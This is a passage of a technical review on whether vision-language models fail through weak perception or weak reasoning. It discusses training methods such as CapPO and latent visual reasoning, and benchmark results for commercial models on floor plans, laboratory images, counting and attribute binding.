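In the chart example, suppose that the two responses with a wrong reading have $D = 1$ and the two with a correct reading have $D = -1$. The four advantages change from +1, +1, −1 and −1 to about +1.11, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.11. The correct reading now has a small net gain of 0.2, but the wrong reading in response 2 still has a gain of 0.9. At this setting, the adjustment favours correct readings but still rewards wrong readings that happen to lead to correct answers, so the added loss has to provide the rest of the correction.

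On five mathematical benchmarks, the average score rose from 44.8 to 48.3 with GRPO and to 50.8 with CapPO. On five general benchmarks, it rose from 59.5 to 61.0 with GRPO and to 61.9 with CapPO. CapPO cut the number of wrong answers on MathVista to 264, of which 45.8%, or about 121, were perception errors. GRPO left about 153 perception errors, and the number of other errors was nearly the same for both methods. CapPO's extra gain therefore seems to come from the model reading or using the picture better.

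Better visual perception in the captioning model explains little of that gain. The overall average was 56.0 when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own descriptions, 56.4 when a model ten times larger wrote them, and 55.6 when a smaller model did, compared with 54.7 for GRPO. Because the model improves by being consistent with its own descriptions, it must already be able to see much of what it had failed to use.

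Chen and colleagues split the training into a perception stage followed by a reasoning stage. They had the model answer each question eight times and sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. The perception stage uses questions that the model always gets right, and rewards the description of the picture that the model writes before it reasons. Part of the reward is the similarity between the picture and the description according to a CLIP-type dual encoder, and part is the share of keywords from a stronger model's description that also appear in the trained model's description. The reasoning stage uses questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and rewards the final answer.

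After a supervised warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% on MathVista. The perception stage alone raised this to 71.4%, the reasoning stage alone to 74.3%, and both stages to 76.0%. When the other stage was also used, perception training added 1.7 points and reasoning training added 4.6. The perception gain depended on a penalty for long descriptions. Without the penalty, the model scored 69.1% after the perception stage, slightly lower than before it. Training on both rewards at once, instead of in separate stages, gave only 72.7%.

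The rewards in the perception stage do little to penalize binding errors, such as attaching colours to the wrong objects. A dual encoder that scores swapped captions about equally would give a description with this error nearly the same reward as a correct one, and the description could also contain most of the keywords.

*See First, Answer Later* (Liu, Leng and colleagues, June 2026) places the perception training before supervised tuning. The model sees a picture and a question and must write down the visual evidence needed for the answer. To test whether that evidence is sufficient, a text-only language model, the "blind reader", tries to answer from it alone. The reward is 1 if the blind reader succeeds and 0 if it fails, with deductions for repetition and no reward if the evidence simply gives away the answer.

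Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 such examples and then tuned it on 20,000 ordinary ones. They repeated the tuning with five data sets and compared each result with a model that had skipped the first stage. The models trained in both stages averaged 0.5 to 3.8 points higher over six benchmarks. Blind readers also did slightly better with the new model's evidence than with the original model's (44.3% against 42.5% on MMStar), although the new evidence was shorter.

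They credit the gains to better visual grounding and rule out extra task-specific training as the cause. The evidence for this is mixed. The largest average gain came after tuning on general-knowledge questions, when scores rose by 7.1 points on ChartQA and 4.1 on TextVQA. Both datasets were among the six sources of the first-stage examples, so these skills were not new to the model. The comparison also lacks a control that received the same 5,000 examples in ordinary training. However, scores also rose on the general-knowledge questions, by 6.9 points, and these questions were not in the first stage.

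Liu and colleagues also blurred the pictures or covered them with noise. The model with the first stage kept a smaller fraction of its ChartQA accuracy than the model without it, which they interpret as greater reliance on the image. Calculating from these fractions, both models scored about 4% on blurred charts, so the fraction fell because accuracy on clear charts had risen. The added correct answers did need a legible picture, however. On GQA, where models can often guess the answer from the question, the fractions were almost identical.

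A blind reader can't tell whether the evidence is true. For the chart question, "the bars stand at 30 and 45" is enough to reach 15, so it would earn the full reward even if the bars had other values. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking* (2026) compared a similar text-only check with human judgement on 979 descriptions. The check rejected 9.2% that people found sufficient and accepted 4.5% that people found insufficient. Like the check, the people judged only whether the text led to the known answer.

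These methods all improve on ordinary training by a few points. Wu and colleagues gained up to 6.0 points on their puzzles by adding a direct reward for correct transcription, but at most 1.3 on three realistic benchmarks. Perception may cause half of the errors, but existing methods remove only a fraction of them. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) also reports that supervising perception improves visual grounding but does not guarantee that the model reasons correctly from what it sees.

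### Reasoning training that weakens perception

*Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) reports that perception and reasoning do not improve independently, and that adding reasoning can harm a model that already perceives well. The model, MERaLiON2-Omni, has 10 billion parameters, is designed for Southeast Asian languages, and takes text, images, video and audio. The team first trained it to perceive and then to reason. The reasoning stage was supervised, using 423,000 text-only examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by 21,300 multimodal ones that a larger language model had checked.

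Accuracy on 197 text-only mathematics problems rose from 25.9% to 37.1%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about regional images, such as local food and landmarks, fell from 91.1% to 79.0%. Errors in reading text from images rose from 8.4% to 14.0% of words, not counting extra words. In one example, the reasoning model described a chest X-ray as showing reduced oxygen exchange, which X-rays cannot show.

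Most of the reasoning data had no images, so the model got a lot of practice answering without them. The loss may therefore come from that choice of data rather than from reasoning itself. The result also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which the team did not use. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the vision score rose during the supervised stage in all three recipes and fell during reinforcement learning in two.

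In MERaLiON2-Omni, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on still images and lower accuracy on audio. The team suggests that on images, the model used the extra words to describe what the picture contained.

### Reasoning in visual vectors

Written reasoning may also be a poor medium for visual detail. Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model*, argue that models lose track of the picture as their written reasoning grows. Their method, VaLR, inserts a short run of "latent" steps before each written step. Normally a model turns its internal vector into a word and uses that word as its next input. In a latent step, the vector becomes the next input, so the model does not have to put visual detail into words. During training, an extra loss pulls these vectors towards the patch features that separate image encoders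 extract from the picture. These separate encoders are not needed after training.

Jeon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way on 450,000 step-by-step examples. The training was supervised, like MERaLiON2-Omni's. The table gives the scores on VSI-Bench, whose questions cover distances, sizes and routes across several views of a space.

| Model | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% |
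| Ordinary supervised tuning | 33.7% |
| Latent steps without the visual loss | 34.0% |
| Latent steps, visual loss from Qwen's own encoder | 39.6% |
| Latent steps, visual loss from DINOv3 | 41.5% |
| Latent steps, visual loss from DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and π³ | 52.9% |

Extra steps of hidden computation gave almost no improvement, so the gain depends on the visual content of the vectors. More than half of the gain appeared only with π³, a model of three-dimensional geometry. With DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 alone, the score was 41.9%. The largest improvement on a benchmark of multi-step spatial questions therefore came from adding spatial knowledge, which is closer to perception than to reasoning. Using Qwen's own encoder raised the score by 5.9 points over ordinary tuning without any new source of visual information, so that result is more relevant to the dispute over training pairs.

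Jeon and colleagues also grouped answers by reasoning length. Accuracy peaked at medium lengths and then fell for two comparison models, while VaLR's kept rising. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so accuracy could fall with length even if the models were still using the image. MERaLiON2-Omni's results on still images also show that accuracy does not always fall with length. Image-like vectors do not always help either, since one version of Miao and colleagues' GAP did worse on visual mathematics.

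### Whether paired supervision had withheld reasoning

These experiments do not support the strong claim that models lacked multi-step reasoning because of paired supervision. The Qwen model in Li and colleagues' study solved 63% of the text-only problems before training with any of the three recipes, an ability that Han and colleagues trace mainly to language pre-training. GRPO can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds, which also suggests that the abilities were present but unreliable. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes the wider question as open. It cites studies in which the original models match or exceed the trained ones when allowed more attempts, and others in which some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards.

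Supervision can also teach reasoning when the example answers contain the steps. Contrary to the critics' complaint, two models that started near zero on both abilities learned to reason about Wu and colleagues' puzzles far better than they learned to transcribe them, because the transcription made up only about 2% of the words in the training answers. Giving the transcription more weight in the loss raised the share of puzzles solved by 10 to 18 percentage points. COMPACT's answers of one or two tokens did not include the steps, and both written solutions and reinforcement learning make up for that.

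"Better reasoning on top of unchanged sight" is closer to the evidence, but it leaves out that the models became better at using what the image encoder had already extracted. Zhang and colleagues' questions about single pictures showed this improvement, as did the gains that CapPO made with a model's own descriptions. It did not require better vision in the encoder or better reasoning in the language model. The encoder changed little as far as probes can measure, and misreadings made up the same share of errors after ordinary GRPO as before.

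Most of these experiments start from Qwen2.5-VL, which Chen and colleagues list as already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the results are limited evidence about training on pairs alone. A model like LLaVA-1.5, tuned only on images with questions and answers, would be a better test of what such pairs leave out.

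## Results from current commercial models

Most of the evidence so far comes from CLIP, LLaVA and small open models, which differ from the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. If training on image-text pairs leaves a lasting weakness in combining visual facts, these systems might still have it. Two recent tests could help show whether they do, because each answer requires several visual steps. In one, models draw floor plans from photographs, and in the other they interpret laboratory images.

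### Floor plans from photographs

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, the connections between them and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. To get a plan right, the agent has to work out, for example, that two photographs show the same room or that a door in one leads to the kitchen in another, and combine these inferences into a single layout.

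Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, compares the connections in the plan with the true ones. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose an apartment has four connections and the agent draws three, two of them correct. The two plans then share two connections out of five, which gives 0.4. The other half combines the number of doors per room (20%), the overall density of connections (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). Andon Labs then rescales the total $c$ against that of a random plan:

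$$\text{score} = \frac{c - c_{\text{random}}}{1 - c_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect plan scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Scores below the random level also count as 0, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page.

Andon Labs released the test in May 2026. The table compares the leading models at that time with the same developers' best current models.

| Developer | Leading model at release | Best model on the current leaderboard |
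|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.265 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 0.586 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.245 | Claude Opus 5.5, 0.512 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 0.362 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.497 |

The leaderboard has no scores yet for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. At release, all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms, but the weaker ones fell behind on which rooms connect to which. The critics would predict this pattern, since listing what is present was easier than relating the parts. The best scores have risen substantially since then.

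Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 0.586 equals the human baseline, but people attempted only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those 12 may be easier or harder than the rest. Confusing left and right was CLIP's worst failure on What'sUp, but an agent that did so throughout a plan would lose no points on this benchmark, because Andon Labs accepts a plan in any rotation or mirror image.

Knowledge of typical apartment layouts may account for part of the gain. According to Andon Labs, the best models record such layouts in their notes, and an agent that knows bathrooms usually open off a hallway can guess some connections without finding the door. The random baseline doesn't correct for these guesses. Testing a control agent that draws typical layouts without seeing the photographs would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

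### Laboratory images, with and without code

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and evolutionary trees. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists answered them independently as a check. One question is which features on a plasmid map (a diagram of a small piece of DNA) are at least 600 units long. A model has to find each coloured rectangle, measure it against the map and compare the result with 600. GLM-4.6V, an open model, instead relied on the typical length of one of the features.

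Lau and colleagues first gave the models only the image and the question, then let them write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the image. The table shows accuracy averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Image and question only | With code | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
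| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the stronger models already encoded much of the necessary knowledge but could not extract the facts directly from the image. Cropping also does some of the binding for the models, as it did in Miranda and colleagues' test of CLIP.

A language model classified the errors made without code. Between 83% and 93% arose in reading the image, and 4% to 11% in calculation. Some of the reading errors are about relations, so weak perception may not explain them all. For example, when asked for the smallest group that contains two given bacteria on an evolutionary tree, GPT-5.6 Sol went by what was close together on the page instead of following the branches.

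*VIALS-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the same 161 questions and always allows code and image tools. Each model answers every question three times, and a question counts as correct only if all three answers are right. On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions correct, or 64%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

These figures are not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 65.8% in the table because they use the stricter rule. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would average 80%, but would get all three attempts right only 51% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, yet they scored 45% and 63%. Much of the difference between leading models is therefore in how consistently they answer questions they can sometimes get right.

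Inspecting the image more did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same, 60% against 59%. On one question, the models had to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, number 22, from its height on a gel:

- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale and the spot over 18 turns and gave the same answer.
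- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times and answered 50 to 70.

Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok used the position of the printed label "22", at about 53 on the scale, instead of the position of the spot itself, at about 49. If so, Grok made a binding error by attaching the label's position to the spot, and measuring more carefully could not correct that.

Models do similarly on charts. On Chartography, a test of specialist charts that appears alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

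### Left, right and counting

In April 2025, some models still had trouble with single-step spatial reasoning. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (*Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, 2025) built TableTest, a set of 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. They tested three open models using eight types of prompt about the same left-right relation. All three recognised the objects on their own at least 96% of the time. The table shows five of the prompts.

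| Prompt | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: the A is to the left of the B | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Choose a statement that does not hold | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B? | 51% | 98% | 85% |
| The ___ is to the left of the ___ | 36% | 26% | 39% |
| The A is to the ___ of the B | 52% | 74% | 84% |

Llama 3.2 was nearly perfect when asked directly but scored 26% when it had to name the two objects in the right order. When given a written description instead of the picture, it scored 96% on the same prompt, so the wording was not the problem. InstructBLIP scored 92% on the last prompt when the answer was "left" and 12% when it was "right", so it almost always said "left".

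Newer open models do better on photographs. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues found that a version of BLIP trained to answer questions scored 56% on their spatial benchmarks. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88% on What'sUp, one of those benchmarks, and 100% on simple synthetic scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model of similar size, scored 73% on What'sUp and 100% on the synthetic scenes.

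The most recent scores for the newest commercial models come from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software. Its *Object Counting Benchmark* includes questions such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack (the answer is 22) or how many workers are standing or kneeling on a steel grid (8). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. This gap is less than one question, because single-run scores rise in steps of about 1.35 points, which implies a set of 74 questions. In August 2025, Roboflow's *GPT-5 for Vision* (2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 4 of 10 questions correctly. The change since then is large, but the questions were different and ten is a very small sample.

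Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* comes closer to testing multi-step reasoning, because its questions require a model to combine several visual facts. One asks which side of a white car was hit, from its driver's point of view. Another asks how many appointments in a weekly calendar are open to a patient who can come only at or after 11:00. Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 93.6%. With minimal deliberation, they still scored 92.9% and 92.3%, so long written reasoning adds little here. However, one of Roboflow's examples is a probability problem that mostly requires reading text and doing mathematics, so not every question depends on the picture.

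### Crowds of similar objects

Tests of binding are harder when the picture contains several objects of the same kind, because a model asked about one person's jacket can answer with the colour of another's. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happens. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 80.1% of the questions correctly and described the wrong object in 5.8% of all its answers. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.5% correctly and described the wrong object in 9.3%. Such mix-ups make up about 29% of Gemini's errors and half of Qwen's, compared with three-quarters of those made by LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that also makes more binding errors in total.

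*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) reports lower scores on a test with many objects of several kinds. On real photographs, GPT-5 was best at matching attributes to objects, scoring 52.8%. Always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%, and people scored close to 100%. Two Gemini 3 models reached 73.0% and 71.8% on synthetic images but only about 46% on real ones. The study appeared in October 2026, but GPT-5 is more than a year old, and neither this test nor the previous one includes scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The two tests are good evidence that recent commercial models still make binding errors, but weaker evidence about the newest models.

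### Shapes and paths that resist description

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 tasks that a model cannot solve by summarising the picture in words and reasoning from the summary. In one, the model follows a tangled rope through its crossings and lists the labels along the way, and in another it counts the fabric patches whose outline matches a template. A program draws each shape and path afresh, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph.

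Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). GPT-5.5 failed every item in 11 of the 17 tasks, and allowing more reasoning barely helped. With so few items, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, but the gap between the models and people is too large for that. Coding agents that wrote their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that these agents often failed to detect when their programs had misread a realistic image.

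GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 belong to an earlier generation than the models that lead Blueprint-Bench 2, so newer models may do better. Still, the results show a weakness in following paths, which is more specific than a general weakness in composition. Captions and written answers can record that a rope connects two labels, but they hardly ever describe its path, so training on text gives little practice in following one. The architecture may also contribute, because these models usually encode the picture once and then reason over the result.

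### From a product's score back to its training

Testing a commercial model can show whether it still struggles with compositional reasoning, but not which part of its training is responsible, because developers combine many training objectives and seldom disclose their data. Likely sources of the recent gains include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, better captions, more spatial data and larger language models. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on two benchmarks does not show which of these produced the gains.

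Tools add further uncertainty, because a system can score well when its code performs a step that the network cannot. Claude Opus 5's rise from 24.4% to 65.8% on VIALS is an example. Roboflow's scores are more direct evidence about the network, because GPT-6.2 Sol used about 1,300 tokens and six seconds per question on the reasoning test, far too little for the long sequences of cropping and measuring that agents used on VIALS.

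High scores like these show that networks trained on images and text can learn to combine visual facts. They do not test the narrower claim that contrastive training alone does not teach this skill, because these products learned from much more than a contrastive loss. Low scores do not support that claim either, since GPT-5.5's failure to follow a rope could come from the loss, the data or the way the model encodes a picture.
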